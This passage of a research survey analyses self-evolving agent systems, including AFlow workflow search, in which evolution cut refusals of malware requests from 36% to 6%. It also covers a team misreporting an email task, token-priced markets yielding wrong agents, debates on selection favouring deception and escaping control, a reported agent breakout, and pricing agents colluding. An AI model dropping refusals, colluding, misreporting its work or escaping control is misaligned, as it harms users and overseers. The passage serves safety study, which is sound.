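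On GAIA, the hand-designed team with no revision scored 72, higher than EvoTeam without its rules. EvoTeam had learned from a mixture of tasks and did not start with a team built for GAIA, so part of the gain from its rules may have made up for a worse starting point.

Cao, He and colleagues say they averaged three runs. But on three of their six sets of tasks, every score in the main comparison corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks. That would be very unlikely if so many scores were averages, so these probably come from single runs. EvoTeam's lead of 0.6 points when the tasks were kept separate is therefore too small to mean much. Its lead of 4 points on mixed tasks is more convincing because it came first on all six sets.

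Most of EvoTeam's improvement seems to come from the text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 58 on GAIA with the unrevised team, 76 with the teams and rules that GPT-5.6-Luna had developed, and 80 with text it had developed itself. A rule developed by one model can therefore work for another. A related result about copying comes from *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft. Language models independently turned written protocols into code, and the resulting programs behaved alike. Two programs written by the same model still behaved alike after agents had changed the protocols, although a shared model may fill gaps in a text in the same way.

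The supervisor in *Evolving Agent Teams* also produced a clear gain. With the same token budget, its best kernel reached 0.74 of FlashInfer's normal speed, while a single Claude Code agent reached 0.51. With a larger budget, the kernel became 1.21 times as fast as FlashInfer. How much of the gain came from redesigning the team is less clear. Cao, Mao and colleagues compare it with a fixed team of four roles, but they give that team's result as 55% in one place and 0.31 in another. The fixed team also had no supervisor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better working rules from the effect of having a supervisor.

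### Lessons that erase other lessons

A team that keeps revising one set of rules can lose earlier improvements. Meta-Team's average score fell from 58.3 to 55.6 when it learned from mixed tasks. Cao, He and colleagues traced one way this can happen in a LOCA-Bench task that required Meta-Team to send individual reminders to students. Meta-Team reported sending 62 emails successfully but failed the check on their contents because it had confirmed only that the addresses existed.

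By then, Meta-Team had collected 119 notes on three of its agents, covering subjects from numerical reasoning to code verification. In its review, it correctly identified the mistake with the emails, then replaced each agent's list with a single note about that mistake. One new note recommended using an agent only for tasks that required changing files, even though the old notes had included advice on using it for calendar work.

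Meta-Team's checks could not prevent this loss. Before saving an edit, Meta-Team checks whether the roles are consistent, the tools exist, the format is valid and the budget allows the change. It does not check whether the new text is better than the old. The team can ask to retry the task, but the published procedure saves the revision regardless of the result.

EvoTeam completed the same task, added one rule about checking the messages, and left its other teams' 198 rules unchanged. This limits the damage a bad lesson can do, although a reviewing model can still ruin the rules of the team it is revising. That model is also instructed not to turn one failure into an unconditional ban.

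### Revision and selection in practice

Meta-Team is directed revision, since it has one current version and edits it after every task. *Evolving Agent Teams* also belongs here, despite its name. Cao, Mao and colleagues say it uses "no population and no crossover", and each team is planned to address the previous team's problems. EvoTeam is mostly directed revision too. It holds many teams at once, but it chooses among them by matching their descriptions to the task and does not copy the ones that score best. It comes closest to selection when it retires rules with a poor record, though a language model makes that judgement.

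A reviser that knows why an attempt failed can accept a temporary loss. The first kernel agent reached 15% of FlashInfer's speed with an approach that had little potential. The second team's kernel was the first to use the difficult WGMMA instruction correctly, but it reached only 6.5%. A program that kept the highest scorer would have discarded it. The supervisor continued with it because the first agent had avoided WGMMA, and the later gains depended on that instruction.

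Selection can work when nobody understands why one version is better, but it needs enough trials to detect the difference. On Ansible, a score based on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Meta-Team's entire gain was 13 points, so 20 tasks would hardly be enough to distinguish the finished team from the original, let alone to measure the effect of one rule.

Trials on such tasks are also expensive. Meta-Team's learning run on Ansible cost $30, with $13 spent on reviews and $17 on attempting the tasks. Even without reviews, $30 would pay for fewer than two rounds of 20 tasks. Selection is much more practical when trials are cheap, as in the 180-game search for constitutions.

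None of the three papers compares revision with selection among competing teams at equal cost. AgentSquare, which searches for good combinations of planning, reasoning, tool-use and memory modules, scored lower than the unrevised team in both comparisons that included it. But it does not vary the rules for handoffs, and Hao and colleagues do not report what its search cost or include it in their reduced-budget test. Cao, Mao and colleagues gave every system a budget of $800 in one test, but the two systems designed for writing kernels in that test do not select among competing teams. K-Search, the better of those two, reached 0.60 of FlashInfer's speed in both of its runs, while Cao, Mao and colleagues' system reached 0.72 and 0.69.

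A system can also use a diagnosis to propose a change and a score to decide whether to keep it. Cao, He and colleagues describe one such system, EMAS, which looks for recurring failures, proposes changes to prompts and links, and accepts a change only after testing it against the current version on paired trials. The search for constitutions also combined the two, since its rewriting model received each parent's results. Testing every edit would take a lot of resources on tasks like Ansible, and a test on 20 tasks would catch only serious damage. But keeping the previous version takes almost no resources and would have let Meta-Team recover its 119 notes.

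## A workflow search that weakened refusals

AFlow, a program from 2024, improves a workflow, the sequence of model calls and handoffs a system uses to produce an answer. A language model studies the workflow's errors and proposes a change, and AFlow scores the changed workflow before building on it. When other researchers used AFlow to make a system better at programming, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, but the share of requests for malicious software that it refused fell from 36% to 6%.

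### How AFlow searches

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents each workflow as a short Python program. The program calls a language model with a particular prompt each time, and ordinary code determines what happens next. It can therefore repeat a step until a test passes, which the loop-free graphs in TCP-MCP could not do. The search changes only the prompts and the code. The search can also use ready-made parts, called operators, for common procedures such as reviewing an answer or running tests. One operator, the ensemble, selects one of several answers to the same question.

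AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The method explores a tree of options and spends more effort on branches that have done well. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is a change to that workflow. The search repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds.

1. AFlow picks a workflow to extend, either one of the best so far or the starting one.
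2. A language model receives this workflow, a log of its errors, and a list of earlier changes to it with their effects on the score. The model then makes one change.
3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems and averages the scores.
4. It adds the change and its effect to the record of the workflow it extended.

The probability of extending workflow $i$, out of $n$ candidates with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, is

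$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

The first term gives every candidate the same chance, and the second gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\alpha$ sets how much a difference in score matters.

With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's workflow solved 94.7% of the test problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. A single direct answer solved 87.0%, and self-consistency with five answers solved 91.6% at more than three times the cost. These costs exclude the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one search on a different task, with the recommended settings, at about $44.

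### Selection without a breeding population

AFlow's search meets the three conditions for selection: workflows differ, a new workflow inherits most of its parent's code, and higher-scoring workflows are more likely to become parents. But AFlow produces one new workflow at a time and never combines two. It also keeps a record of failed changes so the language model can avoid repeating them, whereas a breeding population loses that information when the failures die out.

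The language model's diagnosis may therefore explain much of the result. Zhang and colleagues did not run a proper neutral control. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the effect of scores on the choice among candidates, but a neutral control would also have to admit low-scoring workflows as candidates and hide the scores from the model.

In the search on mathematics problems, the model proposed three times, in identical words, to add an ensemble to the same workflow. The resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, compared with 52.4% for the parent. The code may have differed each time, but the spread shows that a sensible idea did not guarantee an improvement, so testing did contribute something.

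The designers had also suggested ensembles in advance. Their published prompt for the rewriting model recommends generating several answers and then voting on them or checking for a majority. The winning workflows for another programming benchmark and for a set of questions that require several facts use three-attempt ensembles. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that an ensemble also emerged when they removed the ready-made operators, but if they left the prompt unchanged, the model still had a description of the idea.

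### Better code and fewer refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether improving a workflow for one purpose could make it less safe. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The search started from a workflow with a single step that generated an answer. They kept the workflow that did best on the HumanEval test problems. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

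They then gave the starting workflow and the winning one 160 requests from RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for malicious programs such as ransomware and viruses. GPT-4o judged the answers. The request counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Starting workflow | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) |
| Harmful completion | 87 (54.4%) | 133 (83.1%) |
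| Neither | 15 (9.4%) | 18 (11.3%) |

The evolved workflow looked harmless. The model generated three solutions independently, and an ensemble step chose one. Nothing in the workflow mentioned safety or encouraged the model to comply with harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues think the ensemble step amplified unsafe behaviour by favouring more detailed answers. Their example is a request for a program that receives commands from a remote server and sends spam. Two of the attempts only printed a message claiming to have contacted the server, while the third included code to connect to it. The ensemble step chose the third because it followed the description of the program most closely.

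This example shows how an ensemble can make a harmful answer worse, but none of its three attempts was a refusal. The totals suggest that lost refusals mattered more, since refusals fell by 49 and harmful completions rose by 46. If the main effect had been to replace half-finished malicious programs with complete ones, the "neither" group should have shrunk, but it grew slightly. Both effects may have occurred, because the totals don't show what happened to individual requests.

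### The effect of asking three times

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how an ensemble could remove refusals even if the model remained just as likely to refuse each time. Suppose that each attempt refuses with probability $q = 0.363$, the rate of the starting workflow, and that the three attempts are independent. All three then refuse with probability

$$q^3 = 0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

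If the ensemble step always selected code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. The result depends heavily on how the ensemble step selects its answer.

| How the ensemble picks | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Takes code if any attempt produced it | 4.8% |
| Refuses if at least two attempts refused | 30.0% |
| Picks one of the three at random | 36.3% |

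AFlow's ensemble step uses a language model to choose an answer instead of counting votes. The model sees the three answers labelled with letters and returns the letter of the one it considers most consistent. A refusal does not do what the request describes, so the model may well pass over it whenever another answer contains code.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Shao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives similar answers each time to the same prompt. Some requests are also more obviously malicious than others. If the model always refused a quarter of the requests and refused each attempt at the rest 15% of the time, its average refusal rate would still be 36.3%, but it would refuse all three attempts for 25.3% of requests.

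In general, if $q$ varies between requests and the attempts at each request are otherwise independent,

$$\mathrm{E}(q^3) \geq (\mathrm{E}\,q)^3$$

So 4.8% is the lowest rate that three such attempts could produce with an average refusal rate of 36.3%. The measured rate is barely above this minimum, and three such attempts would come that close only if the model were about equally likely to refuse every request, which is implausible. More likely, the model refused less often on each attempt in the evolved workflow than it did in the starting workflow, and the close match with 4.8% is partly a coincidence.

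The search could have weakened refusals by rewriting prompts. In another experiment in the same paper, the same model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before any evolution, ten percentage points more than it did in AFlow's starting workflow, so the way researchers set up a model seems to affect its refusals. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) notes that agents may comply with harmful requests that the same models would refuse as chatbots, and that it is unclear which parts of an agent's context are responsible.

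Shao and colleagues report refusals only for the workflow as a whole. Counting refusals for each attempt would show whether they were lost in the attempts or in the ensemble step. Testing a hand-built ensemble of three copies of the starting step, with no evolved prompts, would show how much of the loss comes from asking three times.

### A property outside the score

HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so the search did not select for refusing them, and refusing an exercise could only lower a workflow's score. A workflow that refused every request for malware would have scored the same as one that refused none, provided they solved the same exercises.

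The ensemble raised the score for much the same reason that it could remove refusals. One correct attempt can be enough even if the other two fail. If each attempt independently solved 81.6% of the exercises, and the ensemble step always chose a correct solution when there was one, the workflow would solve 99.4%, though the real gain was smaller. When a request is harmful, a refusal takes the place of a failed attempt, and the ensemble can discard it in favour of code.

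AFlow's choice of validation problems probably adds to the advantage of ensembles. Before the search, AFlow runs the starting workflow five times and keeps the problems whose scores vary most. The model solves these problems on some attempts but not others, so they are where having several attempts to choose from helps most.

The loss of refusals was thus a side effect of a real improvement in coding. In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, optimisation makes a measure less accurate, but here HumanEval could remain a good measure of coding without detecting the drop in refusals. The case also differs from the predator robots that lost the ability to avoid walls, because the search did not alter the model. The model could still refuse, and returning to the starting workflow would presumably restore the original refusal rate.

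### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one search method, one model and one kind of task, and Shao and colleagues report only one evolved workflow. Another run of AFlow might have produced a workflow without an ensemble. The harmful requests and the exercises both described a Python function for the model to write, so a workflow evolved on mathematics problems might have less effect on requests for malware.

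Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct refused only about a third of the requests to begin with, so extra attempts could lower its refusal rate substantially. Under the same assumptions as before, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests would refuse 97% with a three-attempt ensemble. The share of requests it failed to refuse would triple, from 1% to 3%, but that change would be much harder to detect with 160 requests.

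Shao and colleagues also report safety losses when agents accumulated memories, created and reused tools, or trained on tasks they had generated. Because those methods work differently, these results support the general concern about self-improving agents more than the explanation involving ensembles.

Newer systems still search for workflows that score well on tasks. *HierFlow* (2026) uses a lighter tree search to find the highest-scoring workflow for each part of a task. *Workflow-R1* (2026) reports better results than AFlow from a model that builds its workflow step by step and can change its plan after a failure. A system that retries after failures could also refuse less often if it treats refusals as failures, but these benchmark results don't show whether this happens.

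### Restoring the refusals

Shao and colleagues added to the ensemble step an instruction to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, restoring 12 of the 49 lost refusals. Harmful completions fell from 83.1% to 77.5%, or from 133 requests to 124, a drop small enough that chance could account for much of it.

The ensemble step can return a refusal only if at least one attempt refused. If each attempt still refused 36.3% of the time, the step could have returned a refusal for at least 36.3% of requests, yet the workflow refused only 13.1%. Either the ensemble step often failed to follow its new instruction, or the attempts refused less often than before. If the attempts refused less often, a better instruction for the ensemble step would not be enough to restore the refusal rate.

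Shao and colleagues call this a "patch-style" fix, because someone has to discover the problem before knowing which step to change. A designer can't easily predict which steps a search will add. Putting a safety instruction in every step would avoid that difficulty, but the search also rewrites prompts and could remove the instruction if that raised the score.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) observes that making each model call safe does not make the whole workflow safe. Its method tracks risk from step to step and sets a shared limit for the entire workflow. The paper reports that this method balanced safety and usefulness better than eleven other defences on three benchmarks. The method suits the ensemble problem in principle, since three attempts can be riskier together than any one alone.

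Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every modified component for safety before it goes into use and keeping earlier versions so that people can restore them. They did not test this procedure. Running the 160 harmful requests on the winning workflow would have revealed the drop in refusals, and would have taken much less computation than running them on every candidate.

A designer could go further and have the search reject any workflow that refuses fewer harmful requests than the starting one. A workflow that refused everything would fail the coding exercises. However, the search could favour workflows that recognise the particular harmful requests it uses, so the designer would need a second set for the final test. Neither set would show whether the workflow had begun to refuse legitimate security work, such as writing a program that scans a company's own network for weaknesses.

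## A simulated market that priced one trait and changed another

AFlow's language model proposed changes after analysing each workflow's errors. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the model that rewrote the agents' prompts had no information about the purpose of the changes or how any agent had performed. When the researchers charged agents for every token, the agents came to use about half as many tokens, but their accuracy, which had no price in that market, fell from 37% to 10%.

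### Fines for errors, charges for tokens

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), with new numbers each time. Pilgrim and colleagues switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so any working had to appear in the agent's output, where it counted as tokens.

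Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market it paid a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, while in the other it paid one unit for each token it wrote and nothing for errors. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. The program then picked one of the top five survivors by profit per round, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt to create a new agent.

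If an agent is right with probability $a$ and writes $t$ tokens per problem, its expected income per round is

$$100 - 500(1-a) \quad \text{with fines}, \qquad 100 - t \quad \text{with token charges}$$

It therefore breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens in the second. The table gives the results of these formulas for the average agents at the start and end of the runs.

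| Average agent | Tokens | Correct | Income per round with fines | Income per round with token charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 309 | 37% | −215 | −209 |
| After 25 rounds with fines | 443 | 94% | +70 | −343 |
| After 25 rounds with token charges | 160 | 10% | −350 | −60 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent that used 309 tokens per round had 164 units left after four rounds of token charges and went bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that used 160 lasted 16 full rounds. By the end, the average agent from either market would go bankrupt in about three rounds if moved to the other.

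The pressure eased in the market with fines because accurate agents made a profit and stayed. It never eased in the market with token charges, where the average agent was still losing money at the end. An agent there had to average no more than 140 tokens to survive all 25 rounds. This explains why about two agents per round went bankrupt under token charges, compared with fewer than one under fines.

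### Why the cheaper agents were wrong

A language model writes its output one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each token. The sample problem has a ten-digit answer. An agent that writes out the two products in stages can use each stage to work out the next, but an agent that answers immediately has to get all ten digits right without any intermediate results.

Across the 1,751 agents that completed at least one problem, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong within each set of runs, including those where agents left at random (0.78), so selection did not create it. The two traits are correlated because of the agents' written working.

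Price's equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. Suppose that, under token charges, the number of copies an agent leaves falls steadily with its token use, so that $w = c - bt$ for some positive constant $b$. The selection term for accuracy then depends on

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,a) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,a) = -b\,r\,\sigma_t\,\sigma_a$$

where $r$ is the correlation between tokens and accuracy, and $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations. With $r$ at about 0.8, the result is negative, and selection lowers accuracy even though accuracy appears nowhere in the payment rule. The real relation between tokens and copies was not a straight line, since only the five most profitable agents became parents, but the direction is the same.

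The population changed because the agents that wrote least stayed solvent longest and left more copies. The result resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. But no agent here exploited a loophole, because none had information about the rule or a memory of its earlier rounds.

The correlation depends on the tools available as well as the model. An agent with a calculator could be accurate in very few tokens, so charging for tokens might have favoured agents that used one. A designer who wants to predict how a token price will affect a team therefore needs to measure the correlation with the tools the team will have.

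Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a further experiment that prices both traits. Their averages give a rough idea of how large the second price would have to be. The accurate agents used 283 more tokens per problem than the low-token agents and were right 84 percentage points more often. If each token cost one unit, the accurate agents would earn more only if the fine for a wrong answer exceeded 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. With a smaller fine, the low-token agents would still earn more than the accurate ones despite being wrong nine times out of ten, although an intermediate kind of agent might earn more than either.

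### How much was selection

The population also changed in the neutral control runs, which removed agents at random, with accuracy rising from 38% to 67%. The table compares each market's final averages with its own starting averages and with those at the end of the neutral runs.

| Trait and market | Change since the start | Difference from the neutral runs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, errors fined | +57 points | +27 points |
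| Accuracy, tokens charged | −27 points | −57 points |
| Token use, errors fined | +131 | +60 |
| Token use, tokens charged | −149 | −223 |

Compared with the neutral runs, token charges affected accuracy about twice as strongly as fines did. Comparing only the start and end of each market gives the opposite result. Rewriting alone seems to have pushed prompts towards longer and more careful working, which helped selection in the market with fines and opposed it in the market with token charges.

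Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four differences to selection, but not the rise in token use under fines. When each run with fines is compared with each neutral run, the run with fines ended with higher token use in only about 67 of the 100 pairs. In contrast, every run with token charges ended with lower token use than every neutral run. The experiment therefore shows clearly that selection for fewer tokens lowered accuracy, but not that selection for accuracy raised token use.

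The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral runs was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). But the rise is large, and with ten runs, a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. Claude was rewriting a prompt about an arithmetic service, so it would be surprising if it never added advice such as checking the calculation.

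Differences in problem difficulty may have contributed to the change. All 20 agents received the same problem in each round, so the accuracy figures for the first and last rounds each come from only ten problems. The comparisons between markets and neutral runs avoid this weakness because Pilgrim and colleagues used the same 25 problems for the corresponding run in each condition.

The neutral runs are most comparable to the market with token charges, since both replaced about two agents per round. Even in that comparison, subtracting one average from the other gives only a rough estimate, because Claude may have rewritten prompts about silence differently from ordinary ones.

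### Descent from a single founder

Each run began with 20 founding prompts, all altered copies of one short instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit the result. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded the parent of every later prompt, so they could trace each surviving agent back to a founder.

| After 25 rounds | Founding lines left, on average | Average share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|
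| Tokens charged | 1.3 | 93% |
| Errors fined | 5.1 | 47% |
| Random removal | 6.7 | 32% |

In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every final agent descended from a single founder. This never happened under random removal, although agents left the population at almost the same rate, so turnover alone can't explain the loss of the other founders' lineages.

The payment rule may have sped up the collapse by causing many bankruptcies at once. An agent that used 250 tokens would go bankrupt in the seventh round and one that used 400 in the fourth, so most of the founders probably left within a few rounds of one another. The program then refilled their places from at most five parents. Fines bankrupted agents less consistently, because an agent's balance also depended on luck. Three wrong answers at the start were enough to bankrupt an agent, even if its prompt was better than average.

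A population descended from one founder has fewer different prompts for selection to act on if prices change. This loss may be less serious when a language model makes the mutations than it is in biology, since Claude could add "work step by step" to a terse prompt in a single rewrite. No run tested this by changing prices partway through.

Agents that share an ancestor can have nearly the same prompt, so their results are not independent. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore used one value per run in their significance tests. The correlation of 0.82 comes from 1,751 agents, many of them closely related, so it is less precise than it would be with 1,751 unrelated agents.

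Under fines, the final prompts described "a rigorous mathematics assistant" and included instructions to work step by step, think out loud and double-check calculations. Under token charges, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others forbade any reasoning or explanation. Pilgrim and colleagues chose these fragments as illustrations and did not count how often such instructions appeared.

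None of the published prompt fragments from the market with token charges contains an instruction to guess or accept errors. Someone who reviewed the prompts without testing them might take "silent calculator" for a harmless style choice, and the workflow that lost most of its refusals looked just as harmless.

### From single agents to teams

These results come from one kind of problem and one model, which played the agents and also rewrote their prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They chose five-digit numbers because accuracy in the pilot was close to 50%, which left room for it to rise or fall. The experiment therefore shows that such selection can happen under favourable conditions, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Ten runs per condition were enough to detect the largest effects but could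 easily miss moderate ones.

The market selected individual agents rather than teams. The agents never exchanged messages, traded or relied on one another's work, so they had no routines in the sense of interdependent actions. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately left out communication to rule out collusion and strategy. Their study is the best-controlled case of selection on language-model prompts described here, but it gives no direct evidence about how groups come to work together.

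A team version could have 20 teams, each with a solver, a checker and a rule for what passes between them. Each team would need a shared balance, because with separate balances a checker that wrote very little would outlast one that did its job, and teammates would compete much as unrelated robots do. When a team went bankrupt, the program would copy a profitable team's prompts and handoff rule together. Claude would need to be free to rewrite several of these parts at once.

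The neutral runs would then remove whole teams at random, at the same rate as the markets. Besides tokens and accuracy, the experimenters would need to record how often the checker found an error and whether the agents followed the handoff rule. If errors carried no penalty, a team that stopped checking would immediately save tokens, so checking could disappear much as written working did. With two members per team, each writing once per round, the experiment would need at least 30,000 model outputs, twice as many as the original.

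*Economy of Minds* (2026) comes closer to this in one respect, because its agents interact. They bid in auctions for the chance to act, gain or lose wealth, and leave the population if their wealth becomes negative. A new agent always wins the first auction it can enter, so the system tests every newcomer at least once. But wealth belongs to individual agents, not to teams. The program can also amend a bankrupt agent's prompt to correct its failures, which mixes selection with directed revision. Selection is much easier to distinguish from directed revision in Pilgrim and colleagues' system, because its rewriting is blind.

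### Will deployed systems evolve like this?

Pilgrim and colleagues built their market partly because a dispute about evolution among AI systems had involved few experiments. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued the pessimistic side in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competing AI systems will meet the conditions for selection without anyone arranging it, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and give them more control to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to deceive people and seek power. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where helpers get something back, and he doubts that either condition will hold for systems far more capable than people.

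Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding is also selection, and breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and release, they can select against selfish behaviour.

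Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between companies need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures at the airline, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could deliberately breed lethal systems. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

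*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that selection for usefulness should make AI submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering. This is only partly reassuring, because in earlier work that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, training models for human approval made them more sycophantic at the expense of accuracy, so agreeableness can be another correlated trait.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026. They distinguish breeding, where people choose what to copy, from an ecosystem, where systems copy themselves and nobody sets the criteria. They consider an ecosystem more dangerous but do not think breeding is safe. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that breeding has made animals easier to control, whereas selecting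 AI systems for intelligence could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. They also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction favours the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The argument about intelligence concerns correlated traits, like tokens and accuracy. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can run code and use the internet. Nobody in this exchange offers measurements of how capability and controllability vary together across many agents, like those Pilgrim and colleagues collected for their two traits.

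The two sides also disagree about openly released models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues, in passages that Boudry quotes, say that having many people modify these models makes the situation more like ecology than husbandry, and that some of those people will select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry compares them to the thousands of independent breeders who produced different kinds of dog. He attributes any harm from the systems they breed to human intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

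The market with token charges poses a problem for this reply. People controlled every part of it, so Müller and colleagues would classify it as breeding, but nobody wanted the wrong answers that resulted. Human control over copying therefore does not guarantee a result people want if the payment rule omits something they care about. The experiment also lends little support to Hendrycks's stronger conclusion. Pilgrim and colleagues write that their cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones he describes, but the resemblance is slight because the agents neither sought power nor resisted removal.

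Real customers might also have noticed that nine answers in ten were wrong and stopped paying. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents doing poor work are less likely to succeed where buyers check it. They see more risk where buyers cannot or do not check, which could be the case for much advice and analysis.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, which would make it easier for an ecosystem to begin. Given the stakes, it calls for regulation before the danger is certain.

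Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, and that excessive precaution also harms people, such as those who died from air pollution because countries avoided nuclear power. He also argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because successful deception does not affect how many copies of it will be made. Whether that is true depends on how people use the model. If a company keeps the prompts of its best-selling agents and rewrites the rest, an agent's behaviour towards customers affects which prompts the company copies, whatever happens to the underlying model.

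A reader commenting on Boudry's essay raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can escape control, but evolution would also require altered copies that competed over generations. Boudry expects self-replicating systems to escape eventually, though he thinks defenders could contain them much as they contain computer viruses. He supports a ban on releasing them.

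Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose making the dispute more concrete by checking five things about a deployed system: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether prompts or memories persist from one version to the next, whether something produces variants, whether rewards or sales select among them, and whether the system can act on the outside world. Pilgrim and colleagues' market clearly had inheritance, variation and selection, but a program controlled all the copying, and the agents' only tool was for submitting answers.

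Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of how prompts, memories and tools descend from earlier ones. Such records would show whether one line of prompts was taking over, but not whether higher earnings were the reason. To test that, a company would need its own neutral control. It could, for example, copy some prompts at random in a test environment and compare their descendants with those of the best earners.

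## Agents adapted for profit that collude or misrepresent themselves

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market had no information about their earnings. A company selling through agents would more likely show them their results and have them adjust. Agents adapted this way in two experiments from 2026. In one, pairs of sellers received shared pricing advice and kept their prices above the competitive level. In the other, bidders for contracts rewrote their own instructions and made more false claims. Neither experiment scored agents on buyers' interests. But the sellers already charged high prices and the bidders already made false claims before they adapted, so it is hard to say how much adaptation contributed.

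### Why high prices can suit both sellers

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 unit each to make. Most buyers choose the cheaper one, but some have a favourite, and some buy nothing if both cost too much. With the settings that Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, takes from earlier work, a firm that charges $p_1$ while its rival charges $p_2$ sells

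$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. When both firms charge 1.473, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. At 1.925, the monopoly price, their joint profit is highest. The table, calculated from the formula, includes buyers' surplus, which is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

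| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |

If both firms move to the monopoly price, a score that counts only profit rises, because the firms gain a combined 22.9, even though buyers lose 38.8.

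Charging 1.925 is a convention, because it pays only if the other firm does the same, and both firms would also earn more at 1.7 or 1.8 than at the competitive price. Unlike a driver who switches sides of the road, a firm that undercuts 1.925 gains at first. The best undercutting price, about 1.66, earns it 41.2 in one period. But if the rival then drops to the competitive price and the first firm follows, the first firm earns 63.5 over the two periods instead of 67.5. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep prices high without any communication, an outcome economists call tacit collusion.

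Scoring robots as a group stopped them from gaining by hiding food from their team-mates. Scoring two firms as a group, however, would reward them for cooperating at the expense of buyers.

### One set of advice for two sellers

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each sold one product in a similar market. Each market lasted 30 periods. Each agent had a record of its own prices, costs, sales and profits, but for its rival it had only prices. The two agents could not exchange messages.

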